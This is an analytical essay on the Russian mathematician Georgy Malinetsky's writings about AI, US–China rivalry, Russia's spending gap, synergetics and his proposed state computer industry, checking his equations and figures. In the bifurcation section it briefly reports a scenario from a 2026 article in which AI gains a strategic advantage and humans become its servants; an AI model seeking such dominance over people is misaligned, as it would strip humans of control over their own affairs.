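# Georgy Malinetsky on AI, technological sovereignty and global competition

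## Who Malinetsky is and the theory behind his forecasts

Georgy Malinetsky is a Russian mathematician who writes and lectures about forecasting, computing and Russia's future. He heads the department for modelling nonlinear processes at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow. In his texts since 2020 he has argued that artificial intelligence determines which states lead, that the United States and China are ahead, and that Russia will lose its sovereignty unless it builds its own computing industry. His field is the mathematics of systems whose parts interact strongly, and he uses its vocabulary to discuss history, economics and war. Some of his forecasts rest on equations supported by data, while others use only the field's vocabulary.

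### Career, politics and main texts

The Soviet state founded the Keldysh Institute in 1953 to do the calculations for its atomic and space projects, and Malinetsky holds up those projects as models for the "Computer Project", his proposed state programme for Russian computing. His teacher there was Sergei Kurdyumov, a director of the institute. In a 2023 talk to specialists in international affairs, *Цивилизационные вызовы и большие научно-технические проекты России* ("Civilisational Challenges and Russia's Large Scientific and Technical Projects"), Malinetsky also introduced himself as a member of the scientific council of the Military-Industrial Commission, the state body that coordinates arms production. He said his two posts largely explain how he sees the subject. He also edits several book series, including one on self-organisation, which had passed 100 volumes by then, and "Future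 Russia", which had passed 30.

The earliest of his other main texts on AI is a journal article, *Искусственный интеллект как проблема культуры* ("Artificial Intelligence as a Problem of Culture") (Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov, 2020), which called AI the most important arena of superpower rivalry, ahead of space, world trade and the strategic arms race. *Развитие и освоение компьютерного пространства и стратегическая стабильность* ("The Development and Mastering of Computer Space and Strategic Stability") (Malinetsky, 2023), a 108-page monograph expanded from a conference report, is the fullest statement of the theory. It ties computing to the nuclear balance in which a country that is struck first can still retaliate. In a short polemical essay published on 7 August 2024, *Реабилитируйте науку!* ("Rehabilitate Science!") (Malinetsky, 2024), he welcomed a speech in which Vladimir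 Putin had set numerical targets for research, something he thought most Russian scientists had awaited for thirty years.

Malinetsky, Akhromeeva and Toropygina (2025), all from his department, published a much darker article on AI and culture in *Observatory of Culture*, the journal that had printed the 2020 article. The most recent text is Ivanov and Malinetsky (2026), in *Социальный и гуманитарный контексты искусственного интеллекта* ("The Social and Humanitarian Contexts of Artificial Intelligence"). Vladimir Ivanov is an economist on the Academy's presidium. Their abstract sets aside military uses and economic prospects, so the article deals with rivalry between states only in passing.

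Malinetsky also writes for the Izborsk Club, a circle of nationalist and anti-liberal intellectuals that the novelist Alexander Prokhanov founded in 2012. Its members include the philosopher Alexander Dugin and the economist Sergei Glazyev. The club's members want a strong state, admire both Soviet industry and the tsarist empire, and regard Russia as a civilisation apart from the West. Malinetsky's own writing expresses similar views. In the monograph he accuses the West of pursuing a clash of civilisations and wants Russia to be able to design and make everything it needs. He and colleagues call the events of 1991 a counter-revolution. Readers can tell from these views which conclusions he would welcome, though the views don't make his mathematics wrong.

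### Self-organisation and the Kapitsa equation

Like his teacher Kurdyumov, Malinetsky works in synergetics, the theory of self-organisation, or how order arises in complex systems without outside direction. The German physicist Hermann Haken coined the term from the Greek for "joint action".

In the monograph, Malinetsky starts from the limits of what one person can do. A person making a decision can weigh five to seven factors, can work creatively with five to seven others, and can keep up about 150 social ties. Hierarchy partly overcomes these limits. An aircraft has 1,500 design parameters, so the chief designer sets the half-dozen that matter most, each deputy sets a half-dozen more, and so on down. Ants and bees also have hierarchies, but their societies do not develop. Humans, he argues, can also act together without orders. He sees speech, writing, law, markets, printing and the internet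 as tools that make this easier.

His evidence is a population curve. Thomas Malthus assumed that a population with enough resources grows in proportion to its size,

dN/dt = αN,

so that it doubles at a fixed interval. Malinetsky accepts this for every species from amoebas to elephants, except one. For more than 200,000 years, he holds, humans followed what he calls the Kapitsa equation, after Sergei Kapitsa, who worked on the demography of the planet as a whole:

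dN/dt = N²/(τK²)

Malinetsky and colleagues set τ at 42 years, an average time scale of human life, and K at 67,000, the effective size of a group in which people start to show collective traits. The square makes all the difference. Dividing by N² and integrating gives a hyperbola,

N(t) = τK²/(t_f − t),

where the starting population fixes the date t_f. On this curve each doubling takes half of the time that remains before t_f. If t_f is 2025, a doubling that starts in 1825 takes a hundred years, the next takes fifty and the next twenty-five. Infinitely many doublings fit in before 2025, so the population becomes infinite on a finite date. Mathematicians call this a blow-up regime. Kurdyumov's school developed the theory of such regimes, which may be part of why his pupil likes the example.

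With those constants, τK² is about 189 billion, and the formula correctly gives 2.5 billion people in 1950. But it gives 7.5 billion in 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and nearly 38 billion in 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. Malinetsky never expected the population to become infinite. He and his co-authors call such solutions approximations that fail once limiting factors set in, and they point out that growth slowed sharply within a single generation as societies moved from high death and birth rates to low ones. This slowdown interests him most, because he thinks humanity is going through the sharpest turn in its history.

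The curve summarises a few centuries of growth well. Extended back 200,000 years, it gives a population of about 940,000, which nobody can check. The N² term implies that growth per head rises with population. That could happen because people freely pass life-saving techniques to their neighbours and children, as Malinetsky thinks, or because larger populations had more inventors and conquerors spread the inventions by force. The curve fits both explanations. Malinetsky and his two co-authors count this work as "mathematical history", a field that Kapitsa, Kurdyumov and one of the three began to build in the 1990s, and they propose to judge the field's maturity by its forecasts. By that standard the Kapitsa equation falls short, because it describes the past well but stopped working just when a forecast would have been most useful.

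Malinetsky also uses self-organisation to explain modern AI. In the talk he recalls Kurdyumov telling his students to wait ten or twenty years for the theory to change the world. He thinks neural networks have proved Kurdyumov right, because they adjust the connections between their artificial neurons in training without a programmer writing the rules. His favourite example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Ke Jie in May 2017, which he believes learned only by playing against itself. That description fits AlphaGo Zero, which its developers announced that October and which learned from the rules alone. The version that beat Ke Jie began its training on human games, though this doesn't undermine Malinetsky's general point.

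### Third nature

Malinetsky describes computers and networks as a "third nature", after the biosphere (the first) and the technosphere of factories, houses and roads (the second). He compares this third nature to the nervous system of society and thinks it changes how people organise themselves.

In the monograph, Malinetsky backs this with three rules of thumb about the value of a network with N members. Under Sarnoff's law, which dates from the days of radio, a broadcast network's value is proportional to its audience, N. Under Metcalfe's law, the value of a network whose members can contact each other is proportional to N², which is roughly how the number of possible pairs grows. Reed's law is based on the number of possible groups, so value rises exponentially with N. He writes that the internet has moved society from Sarnoff's law to Reed's.

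Thirty people make 30 listeners, 435 pairs and more than a billion possible groups, but almost none of those groups will ever meet. If each person can keep up only 150 ties, as Malinetsky himself says, a network has at most 75 working ties per member, since each tie joins two people. The total then grows no faster than the number of members. The internet has plainly made it easier for strangers to act together, but the exponential count of possible groups adds nothing to that point.

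He has also changed his mind about the effect of computing, or at least become more pessimistic about it. The monograph describes computer space as a field for the creativity of the Russian people and a chance to improve life quickly, with China as the example. Two years later, Malinetsky and colleagues wrote that a flood of useless information produces a kind of social autism, that computers consume the free time of billions of people, and that the "computer" way of life destroys self-organisation. Both views can be true of different uses, but then the theory does not predict whether more computing brings more order or less. The answer has to depend on something else, such as who builds the networks and why.

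### Is Russia at a bifurcation?

A bifurcation point is a value of a parameter at which a system's behaviour changes in kind, so that small influences can decide its course. Malinetsky says the term came from Henri Poincaré in 1885, and explains it in the monograph with a school equation, x² = λ. The equation has no real solutions when λ is below zero and two, +√λ and −√λ, when λ is above zero, so the bifurcation happens at λ = 0.

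When λ is positive, a process described by the equation can settle into more than one solution, and Malinetsky uses Buridan's ass to explain how it ends up in one of them. The donkey starves between two equal heaps of hay because it has no reason to prefer either, but a real donkey would eat, since some small accident would tip it toward one heap. He says communities at a bifurcation may be just as sensitive to small parties, single people, and even books and articles. He places both Russia and the world at such a point, and wants Russia to come out on the rising branch.

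The equation Malinetsky printed shows that the number of solutions jumps from none to two, but it does not include time, so it cannot describe a choice between them. That requires a rule of motion, and the obvious rule for this equation, dx/dt = λ − x², does not reproduce the donkey's choice between two equal options. Only +√λ is stable. A system that starts near −√λ moves away from it, either up to +√λ or down without limit. A different textbook equation, dx/dt = λx − x³, has the property he wants. Its single stable state at zero becomes unstable as λ turns positive, two new stable states appear at ±√λ, and a tiny push decides between them.

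The larger problem is connecting any such equation to Russia. For population, he had a variable, constants and data to check them against. When he says Russia is at a bifurcation, he names neither an x nor a λ, and he introduces the idea by remarking that people often say so. The claim could be tested, because a system recovers from disturbances more and more slowly as it nears the point where a stable state disappears. Under dx/dt = λ − x², the rate of return to +√λ is 2√λ, which falls to zero as λ does. To check whether a country was near such a point, one could look for lengthening recoveries in its economic records. Without evidence of that sort, "Russia is at a bifurcation" means that choices made now could matter a great deal. Many people believe that without knowing any of the mathematics, and it may well be true, but synergetics adds no support for it.

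The 2026 article uses the word "bifurcation" more loosely still. Ivanov and Malinetsky print a chart from an earlier paper by Ivanov, with IQ on the vertical axis and a curve for machine intelligence that crosses the human one. They call the crossing a "bifurcation point", though two curves crossing on a graph are not a bifurcation. In what they label a catastrophic scenario, AI gains a strategic advantage after this point and people become its servants or slaves, if it still needs them. They think this can happen only if people let it.

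A mathematical analogy elsewhere in the same article works better. The equation z³ = 1 has three roots among the complex numbers, and Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step, leads to one of them. The starting guess determines which one. The borders between the three regions of starting guesses are fractal, so near a border a tiny change in the guess can lead to a different root. Ivanov and Malinetsky suggest that neural networks can misrecognise things in the same way. A tiny change to a picture does often change a network's answer, as anyone can test, although networks do not classify pictures by solving cubic equations.

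### Long waves and the date of 2018

Malinetsky bases his timetable on Kondratiev waves, supposed upswings and downswings of the world economy that last 40 to 60 years. Nikolai Kondratiev described them in the 1920s, though the monograph misdates this to the 1980s. Malinetsky assigns leading industries to each wave: heavy engineering, steel and electric motors to the third (1895–1945); cars and mass production to the fourth (1945–1980); and electronics, computing and the internet to the fifth (1980–2018). He expects the sixth to last until 2060. AI is one candidate to drive it, alongside biotechnology, virtual reality, new medicine and robotics.

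He thinks the Soviet leadership probably underrated the fifth wave and that the country lost its leading position as a result. He believes the industries of the sixth wave are being decided now, and says Russia spends 350 times less on AI than China. His urgency comes much more from these concerns than from the equation x² = λ.

The dates of the waves are uncertain, though. Malinetsky's own fourth and fifth waves last 35 and 38 years, short of the 40 he gives as the minimum. Glazyev believes in the waves and thinks the evidence for them is sufficient, but he concedes in *Современная теория длинных волн в развитии экономики* ("The Modern Theory of Long Waves in Economic Development") that researchers do not agree even on the chronology. In *The Sixth Kondratieff Wave and the Cybernetic Revolution*, Grinin and Grinin expect the sixth wave to merge in the 2030s and 2040s with the last phase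 of a technological revolution that began in the 1950s. Their dates would give a government less reason to hurry than Malinetsky's would.

His later work raises a worse problem for the theory. If leading industries lift the economy, computers should have done so during the fifth wave, but Malinetsky and colleagues, relying on a 2017 magazine article, say they did not. American multifactor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital together, grew by as much as 2.5% a year between 1958 and 1969, fell in the early 1970s and barely changed when information technology spread in the 1990s. The theory of long waves does not guarantee that AI will do better in the sixth wave, and Ivanov and Malinetsky write only that they would very much like it to.

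## Why he sees AI as a contest led by the United States and China

Malinetsky also has a political reason for urgency, separate from his argument about long waves. He argues that civilisations compete, that command of key technologies decides who wins, and that AI is now the most important of these technologies. He sees the United States and China as the leaders in AI. He cites Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and concludes that Russia must become a third AI superpower.

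He is right about the two leaders. His picture of the West and his figures for Russia's lag are much weaker.

### Do civilisations have to fight?

Malinetsky does not want a fight between civilisations. He sides with Putin, who said in October 2023 that there are many civilisations and none is better than another. He accuses the West of pursuing a clash, which he traces to the American political scientist Samuel Huntington, who published *The Clash of Civilizations and the Remaking of World Order* in 1996. In the 2023 talk he summarises the book as a forecast of merciless struggle among eight civilisations over dwindling resources. He says Huntington expected Russia to leave world history within 10 to 15 years, broken up by a split between the some 70–80% of Russians who held Soviet values and the 10–15% who preferred the Western way of life. In the monograph Malinetsky adds that the theory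 rules out dialogue between civilisations.

Huntington did count seven or eight civilisations and expect conflict along the borders between them, but he thought they would fight mainly over culture and identity. He called Russia a "torn" country, meaning one whose leaders had tried to move it from one civilisation to another. Malinetsky's summary better fits the countries Huntington called "cleft", such as Ukraine, where large groups belong to different civilisations and a break-up is possible. Huntington also did not expect Russia to vanish. His last chapter imagines a world war in 2010, then fourteen years away, in which Russia fights on the American side against China. A Western government that followed his advice would treat Russia better than Malinetsky fears. Huntington wanted the West to accept Russia as the leading state of the Orthodox world, stay out of conflicts inside other civilisations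 and look for values that all civilisations share.

His other evidence of Western intentions is a statement he attributes to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that in the twenty-first century America will develop against Russia, at Russia's expense and on its ruins. Malinetsky gives no source. In Polygraph's *Zbigniew Brzezinski*, fact-checkers funded by the American government examined a close variant printed by a Russian news portal and found it nowhere in Brzezinski's published works. He may have said something like it aloud, but until someone finds a record, the quotation is not evidence of Western intentions. Malinetsky also quotes George Friedman, the head of a private intelligence firm, who wrote in 2009 that Russia would fall apart even without a war and that its military power would collapse soon after 2020. Malinetsky calls this bad forecast part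 of the West's "scenario", which confuses predicting a collapse with planning one.

The more than 10,000 sanctions he mentions are better evidence of hostility. But most of them followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Huntington had thought a war between Russians and Ukrainians unlikely because the two peoples are so close in culture. Huntington's theory is therefore a poor explanation of the war that cut Russia off. Malinetsky's argument would be little weaker without it, because a country whose suppliers may stop selling to it has a reason to make some things itself, whatever civilisation the suppliers belong to.

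### Does the leader in AI rule the world?

Malinetsky then argues that technology decides the outcome, relying on the futurologist Alvin Toffler, who divided the world into civilisations of the hoe, the assembly line and the computer. Those with computers beat those with assembly lines, and both beat those with hoes. Malinetsky places Russia at the bottom, among the suppliers of raw materials, and wants to move it to the top. His historical example is the Spanish conquest of the Americas, in which the Spanish had several key technologies that their opponents lacked.

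Technology clearly matters in these contests, but it is harder to show that it decides them. Smallpox and many thousands of local allies also helped the Spaniards. The Soviet Union broke up even though it matched the United States in nuclear weapons. Malinetsky would answer that it had fallen behind in computing, which is true, but it had plenty of other troubles.

He also weakens the claim later in the monograph, where he writes that technical development is slowing and that civilisations will probably reach the same level of technology in time. If so, a country that is behind in AI today has lost some years but can still keep its place in history.

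Putin's remark appears in the talk, the monograph and the 2024 essay. In the monograph Malinetsky writes that events fully confirm it, referring to ChatGPT, which by then wrote better code than novice programmers. That example shows that AI is useful and improving, but not that the country with the best version will dominate the others. Putin went on to say that he would not want anyone to hold such a monopoly, and that Russia, if it led, would share AI with the world as it shares nuclear technology.

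The remark also fits badly with the rest of Malinetsky's argument. His alarm is justified only if the leader in AI takes everything, while his plan requires that several countries can be AI superpowers at once, as he hopes. If the leader takes everything, China is already in deep trouble in second place, and Russia would be no safer in third place than it is now. But if there can be several AI superpowers, no country will rule the world by leading, and the penalty for coming third or fifth may be modest.

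### America's home ground and China's way out

Malinetsky thinks the Americans "play on their own ground" because they built the internet. He takes this from the memoir of Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who revealed American mass surveillance in 2013. Snowden wrote that over 90% of the world's internet traffic passes through equipment that the American government or American companies developed, own or run. Malinetsky concludes that anyone who wants to challenge American dominance in computing has to build alternative systems, and China is doing so.

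Snowden was writing about surveillance, where controlling the cables and routers gives a direct advantage. In AI the advantage is less direct and comes from companies that built their businesses on the internet and now have the money, data and engineers to train large models. China has such companies too, including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

Malinetsky bases his explanation of China's rise in AI on Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor who once ran Google's Chinese business and whose book *AI Superpowers* is named for the two countries. In Lee's account, Chinese firms began by imitating American products. Then local engineers, with state support, competed fiercely to improve the products and adapt them to the Chinese economy. Ke Jie's defeat by AlphaGo spurred them on. Malinetsky reports that the Chinese found it more striking than the first Soviet satellite or the Moon landing.

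He reprints a table from Lee's book that divides ten points between the United States and China in each of four fields of AI. The fields are internet AI, which recommends things to users; business AI, which analyses company records; perception AI, which recognises faces and speech; and autonomous AI, which drives cars and runs robots.

| Field | US–China, 2019 | US–China, forecast for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
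| Internet AI | 5–5 | 4–6 |
| Business AI | 9–1 | 7–3 |
| Perception AI | 4–6 | 2–8 |
| Autonomous AI | 9–1 | 5–5 |

In total, the United States led by 27 points to 13 in 2019 and was forecast to trail by 18 to 22 in 2024. These totals assume that the fields matter equally, which Lee did not claim, but the shift towards China is clear. The forecast now looks too favourable to China. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), the security company Recorded Future compared funding, regulation, talent, adoption, models and computing power, and judged China unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States by 2030. The table also has no field for the large language models that have dominated AI since. Because each row splits ten points between the two countries, it cannot show how far behind Russia or any other country is.

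Malinetsky also draws a lesson from Chinese schools. He describes strict limits on children's use of phones and online games, and points to the 2018 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in which China came first in reading, mathematics and science, while Russia came between 30th and 33rd. But the limits he lists date from 2021 and 2023, so they can't have produced the 2018 scores. He also mentions in passing that only four Chinese provinces took part.

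China's example supports him on one point. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Alexander Ilyinsky thinks this pushed China to speed up its own work (*Artificial Intelligence and New Geopolitics*, 2026). But Russia cannot match the size of China's home market. Chinese firms could grow large by selling to 1.4 billion people, and Russia has about a tenth as many.

### How large is the spending gap?

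In the talk, Malinetsky says that Russia spends 300 times less on AI than China. In the monograph and the essay, he says 350 times less. He gives no source for either ratio and does not say whether he counts only state money or private money too. He proposes raising Russian spending by a factor of 200 to 250. If China's spending stayed the same, this would bring Russia to between 67% and 83% of China's level using the first ratio, or between 57% and 71% using the second.

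Figures from the time allow a rough check. In *Large AI Spaces and Russia's Strategy in the Context of the "Sanctions War"*, the Russian analyst Roman Vykhodets (2022) puts the funding of China's national AI strategy at about $32 billion up to 2030, and that of Russia's federal AI project at 36.3 billion roubles up to 2024. At the late 2021 rate of 74 roubles to the dollar, the Russian sum is about $490 million, so China's total is about 65 times as large. However, the two sums cover different periods. If China's covers the thirteen years from 2017 and Russia's covers four years, China plans to spend about $2.5 billion a year and Russia about $120 million, a ratio of about 20 to 1.

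Counting private money on only one side gives a ratio much closer to Malinetsky's. Vykhodets puts American spending at about $30 billion a year, including $24 billion of private investment in 2020. That is roughly 245 times the yearly budget of the Russian federal project. Malinetsky may have made a similar comparison for China. If so, his figure isn't absurd, but it leaves out whatever Russian companies spend.

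The size of the gap varies by measure. Vykhodets reports 103,900 AI patent applications from China and 387 from Russia, a ratio of nearly 270, though he warns that China makes a particular effort to file patents. Among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in November 2021, China's machines had about nine times the combined power of Russia's seven. Russia was far behind on every measure, but a ninefold gap and a 350-fold gap call for different policies.

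Ilyinsky puts the 2024 federal budget for AI at 5.2 billion roubles. Malinetsky's proposed 200- to 250-fold increase would bring it to 1.04–1.3 trillion roubles a year, or about $12–14 billion at 90 roubles to the dollar. That is more than half of what Russia now spends on all research and development, which is $21–23 billion by the monograph's figures (1–1.1% of a GDP of a little over $2 trillion). Putin's target of spending 2% of GDP on research and development by 2030 would roughly double the total, but Malinetsky's AI budget would take most of the new money, leaving little for biotechnology, which he also wants to make a national priority.

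Russian specialists have asked for far less. The *Artificial Intelligence Almanac* (2021), by the NTI Competence Center for Artificial Intelligence, a group at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, likewise found Russia lagging and recommended three to five times more funding for AI research. A government could carry out such an increase within a few years and then see whether it had worked, though it would not make Russia a superpower.

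### Companies and growth

To show where economic power now lies, Malinetsky lists the world's ten most valuable companies in April 2023 and says that nine are American. Only eight are, because the list includes Saudi Aramco and China's Tencent. It also omits Nvidia, which was worth more than $600 billion that month and belonged in the top ten. The omission is odd in an argument about AI, because most of the leading models were trained on Nvidia's chips.

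These slips do not weaken his main point, which comes from comparing the list with the ten most valuable Russian companies. Nine of these extract or process oil, gas or metals, and the tenth is a bank, Sber. All ten together were worth about 24 trillion roubles (about $325 billion) in February 2023, while Tencent alone, last on the world list, was worth $455 billion. The contrast holds even though Malinetsky assigns all ten Russian companies to the age of steel and heavy engineering, which is unfair to Sber, one of the country's main developers of AI.

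His growth figures are less reliable. In the monograph he writes that Russia's GDP rose by 10% in thirty years. Eight months later, in the essay, he repeats the claim in nearly the same words but gives the rise as 30%. He doesn't give a starting year, and the result depends heavily on it because Russia's economy shrank so fast in the early 1990s. In both texts he says China's GDP grew 35-fold, which would take average growth of 12.6% a year for thirty years. China's official growth after inflation averaged about 9%, which makes a 13-fold rise. Thirty-five is closer to the increase in current dollars, and on that measure Russia's economy also grew several times over. He seems to have used a figure adjusted for inflation for Russia but not for China. China's economy did grow much faster than Russia's, but the gap is smaller than he says.

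### Could Russia come third?

As of late 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Russia has no model in either group. The investment gap is even wider. Ilyinsky cites Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. Even spread over ten years, the annual amount would be more than 800 times the Russian federal AI budget for 2024. This ratio exaggerates the gap because it compares a private plan with a state budget, but the gap would still be large after any sensible correction.

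Malinetsky is therefore right to name the United States and China as the leaders today, though the choice was less obvious when he began writing about them. Vykhodets noted in 2022 that many specialists counted the European Union as a third leader, and Japan then had more supercomputing power than China. To take third place, Russia would have to pass the European Union and Japan, which Malinetsky hardly discusses.

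He cites search engines as proof that Russia has the talent, saying that only the United States, China and Russia managed to create their own. South Korea also has one, Naver, as does the Czech Republic. But Yandex did compete successfully with Google in Russia, which few companies have done anywhere. Its success suggests that Russian engineers can compete when they have a market to serve.

This may not be enough to make Russia a third superpower. Carnegie Endowment's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) held that Russia had no chance of catching the two leaders even if it made AI its highest priority, but that it could become a serious player and lead in certain areas. That was before the invasion of Ukraine and the resulting sanctions. Vykhodets, writing as the sanctions took effect, saw two blocs forming, one led by the United States and the European Union and the other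 relying on China's money and technology. He thought Russia was being pulled into the Chinese bloc because its options in the West had narrowed sharply.

Ilyinsky is more hopeful. He agrees that the United States and China lead but denies that everyone else must choose between them. He thinks Russia, India and Brazil can develop AI in their own ways and help set international standards. His evidence is mostly their scientific traditions and skilled people, and the Russian budget he quotes looks too small for a future centre of power. The jurist Belikova, in *Russia–China–USA in the race for artificial intelligence*, also describes a future that doesn't require Russia to match China's spending. She considers it realistic that the powers will divide into spheres of influence and cooperate on neutral subjects such as medicine, climate and AI crime.

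They do require it to keep some freedom of choice, and Ilyinsky shares one of Malinetsky's worries about this. Ilyinsky warns that Russia could gain a good deal from Chinese technology but lose its long-term independence in the process. Malinetsky rejects any policy of buying from the East what Russia used to buy from the West.

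## His plan for technological sovereignty: a state computer project

Malinetsky wants Russia to develop and make its own technology instead of buying it from the East. Like the Russian government, he calls this goal technological sovereignty, but he sets a much higher standard for it. He proposes a state programme to build a complete computing industry, though even that may not meet his standard.

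### Two definitions of sovereignty

In May 2023 the government approved a Concept of Technological Development to 2030. It defined technological sovereignty as having critical and "cross-cutting" technologies that are developed at home, present in the country and under national control. Cross-cutting technologies, such as AI, are those that many industries use. According to PortNews' *Concept of Russia's technological development by 2030 to be approved* (2023), Andrei Belousov, then a deputy prime minister, said the target was to cut a "coefficient of technological dependence" by a factor of 2.5. In *On the Goal Attainability of the Current Concept of Technological Development*, Koshkareva (2024) criticised the government for departing from standard statistical indicators and choosing poor reference points.

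Vladimir Putin went further in his address to parliament on 29 February 2024, calling for Russia to control all the key technologies in health and food security, become sovereign in fields such as machine tools, robotics and transport, and make globally competitive products in space and nuclear energy. He also wanted the share of Russian high-tech goods on the domestic market to rise by half in six years.

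Malinetsky welcomed the address but thought the Concept missed the main point. In his 2024 essay he writes that a sovereign country has to be the best in the world in several industries, and that repeating what others did 5–10 years earlier does not make it sovereign.

Russia could meet the government's definition of sovereignty with old technology, as long as the technology was Russian. Malinetsky's definition would let it import every phone, as long as it led in enough other things. He names Germany and Japan as countries with leading industries. Both buy their most advanced chips abroad, but chipmakers everywhere need German optics and Japanese chemicals, so cutting either country off would be expensive. National control protects a country if its suppliers stop selling, while leadership gives it something to bargain with. Malinetsky wants both, so his plan is very large.

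### The broken innovation cycle

Malinetsky blames Russia's lag on a broken "innovation cycle". He explains the cycle by comparing national science to a car driven by the country's leaders. Basic research shows what lies ahead, applied research produces working samples, and development turns these into cheap and reliable products, whose sales pay for the next round.

| Stage | Part of the car | Relative cost | Time to a result |
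|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Navigator | 1 rouble | 40–50 years |
| Applied research | Engine | 10 roubles | 10–15 years |
| Development | Wheels | 100 roubles | 1–3 years |

He says that applied research produces about 75% of inventions and that Russia closed most of its applied institutes in the 1990s. He compares the resulting research system to a car with no engine, which more petrol will not move. He points out that the nuclear industry kept its applied institutes and has done well.

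The costs are only illustrative, since a country that spent in these proportions would give basic research less than 1% of the total, whereas in the United States it gets about 15%. The times matter more for his plan, because an applied institute that opened today would need 11 to 18 years to get its first products to market, too late for any 2030 target. Malinetsky seems to accept this, since he writes that thirty years of hard work with full state support could transform the situation.

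The closures can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union had all its applied institutes and still fell behind in computing. Malinetsky offers a better explanation in the same essay, when he asks why Russian business has not supported science. Companies have little reason to spend years developing a product when they can buy a foreign one cheaply. A Russian investor also lacks reliable experts to judge an invention and would struggle to find the hundreds of suppliers that a high-tech product needs. In Silicon Valley, by his figures, investors fund seven proposals in a thousand, and large companies buy what the small ones invent. Russia has few companies that could do the same. If that is the problem, new institutes would produce more inventions that nobody buys. Sanctions have helped a little by removing many of the foreign products.

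### Missed chances

Malinetsky believes the Soviet Union could have remained among the leaders in computing, and he describes its history in the field as a series of missed chances. Anatoly Kitov, an army colonel, wrote to Nikita Khrushchev proposing a national network of computing centres to manage the economy and the armed forces, but Khrushchev's government did not support it. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov and his colleagues later designed OGAS, a network for economic planning in which 100 large centres would direct 20,000 local ones. They estimated that it would cost 20 billion roubles and earn that back four times over after 15 years. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, backed nearly all of the plan. In the 2023 talk, Malinetsky says that officials at the Central Statistical Administration and elsewhere blocked the project because they feared for their jobs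 and powers. The American historian Benjamin Peters also blames infighting among officials in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016).

Leonid Brezhnev's government deserves at least as much blame as Khrushchev's for the country's lost chance, though Malinetsky says in the talk that it was lost under Khrushchev, between 1953 and 1964. The decision Malinetsky regrets most dates from 30 December 1967, and the leadership turned down the full version of OGAS in 1970. Both came under Brezhnev.

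Malinetsky writes that a decree issued that day in 1967 ordered Soviet institutes to stop their own designs and copy the IBM System/360, an American family of computers from 1964. This oversimplifies the decree, which launched a unified family of Soviet computers but did not end the argument about which foreign model to follow, if any. Boris Malinovsky, a Soviet computer engineer who wrote a history of the field, published notes from a December 1969 meeting at which officials and scientists were still weighing IBM against the British firm ICL. Original work also continued. By Malinetsky's own account, Soviet factories made the BESM-6, a Soviet-designed machine, until 1987, and the institute behind it went on to design the Elbrus computers.

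He also quotes Edsger Dijkstra, who called the decision the West's greatest victory in the Cold War. Dijkstra, a Dutch programming pioneer, thought the System/360 was badly designed, so his joke was partly at IBM's expense. It is weak evidence of what the Soviet Union would have built instead. Malinetsky concedes that the country had too few design bureaus and programming centres of comparable quality, and that things might now be far worse if it had not copied. That concession seems right, and it weakens his claim that copying was ruinous.

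### One ministry, from wafers to phones

Keldysh thought a country should have one or two strategic priorities that both the people and the leadership accept. His reason was that few people can lead projects of that size and a state can support only a few such projects well, not that money was lacking. The council of chief designers for Soviet spacecraft had six members, and 12 to 15 people determined much of the atomic project. Malinetsky chooses biotechnology with medicine as one priority and computing as the other. He complains that the science ministry lists eight priorities and 27 critical technologies.

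Malinetsky wants a Ministry of Mathematical and Computer Industry, under a deputy prime minister, to run the Computer Project. His models are the Soviet ministries for nuclear weapons and space. The atomic ministry employed more than 800,000 people, about 8,000 of them scientists, and the space programme drew on more than 1.5 million people and 1,200 factories. The new ministry would be responsible for everything from silicon wafers and the machines that process them to Russian phones, routers and supercomputers. He also wants large companies to compete for parts of the work, and he wants better pay for chip engineers, who he says earn about a tenth of what programmers do.

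A ministry would at least make someone responsible for the job, which a science ministry, a presidential council and a government commission now share. But the Soviet Union had a Ministry of the Electronic Industry from 1965 and still fell behind. The bomb was also easier for a ministry to deliver, since the state was the only customer and needed just a modest number of working bombs. Malinetsky recognises this difference, writing that computing requires mass civilian production and a whole industrial environment, whereas the Soviet projects required working samples. But he does not explain how a ministry modelled on those projects would make phones that people want to buy.

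Malinetsky answers three objections to the project. One is that Russia has no leaders like Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the atomic project. Malinetsky replies that large tasks produce such people. He may be right, but if so, Keldysh's main reason for having only one or two priorities no longer holds.

Others say the world market has no room for Russian chips. Malinetsky answers that Peter the Great did not ask whether the world's fleets had a niche for Russian ships. But a chipmaker, unlike a navy, has to find buyers, because it has to keep paying for new plants. Malinetsky quotes an industry expert who put the price of a plant for 3-nanometre chips at $15 billion, its successor two years later at $18 billion, and the one after that at $20 billion.

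His reply about physical limits is better. Chipmakers have long doubled the number of elements on a chip every two years, but the atoms in a silicon crystal repeat every 0.543 nanometres, so the elements cannot keep shrinking forever. Malinetsky argues that a slowdown among the leaders gives Russia a chance to catch up, though Russia would need to get the machines. He also expected the leaders to slow down because customers already had what they wanted, but demand for AI chips has since given chipmakers a strong reason to continue.

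### Chips and minifabs

Chipmakers label each generation of chips with a length in nanometres, which used to be the size of the smallest element. Chips with smaller elements are faster and use less power. Mikron, Russia's leading producer, makes 90–180-nanometre chips, while the Taiwanese company TSMC was mass-producing 3-nanometre chips when Malinetsky's monograph appeared. He estimates that Russia is about 20 years behind and says state plans would cut the lag to 10 years by 2030, when Russia would reach 5 nanometres.

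That is much more ambitious than the draft programme that Russian newspapers described in April 2022, which aimed for 28 nanometres by 2030. TSMC reached that level in 2011, so Russia would be 19 years behind. A. S. Dmitriev, an expert whom Malinetsky quotes at length, thought Russia would need 15 years and very large investments to get to where TSMC already was. Malinetsky is optimistic because the Soviet Union built its car, aircraft and nuclear industries quickly.

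He hopes that small plants, or "minifabs", will make the job cheaper. In the talk he reproduces a comparison from an article on microelectronics:

| | Megafab | Minifab |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $3–5 billion | $5–20 million |
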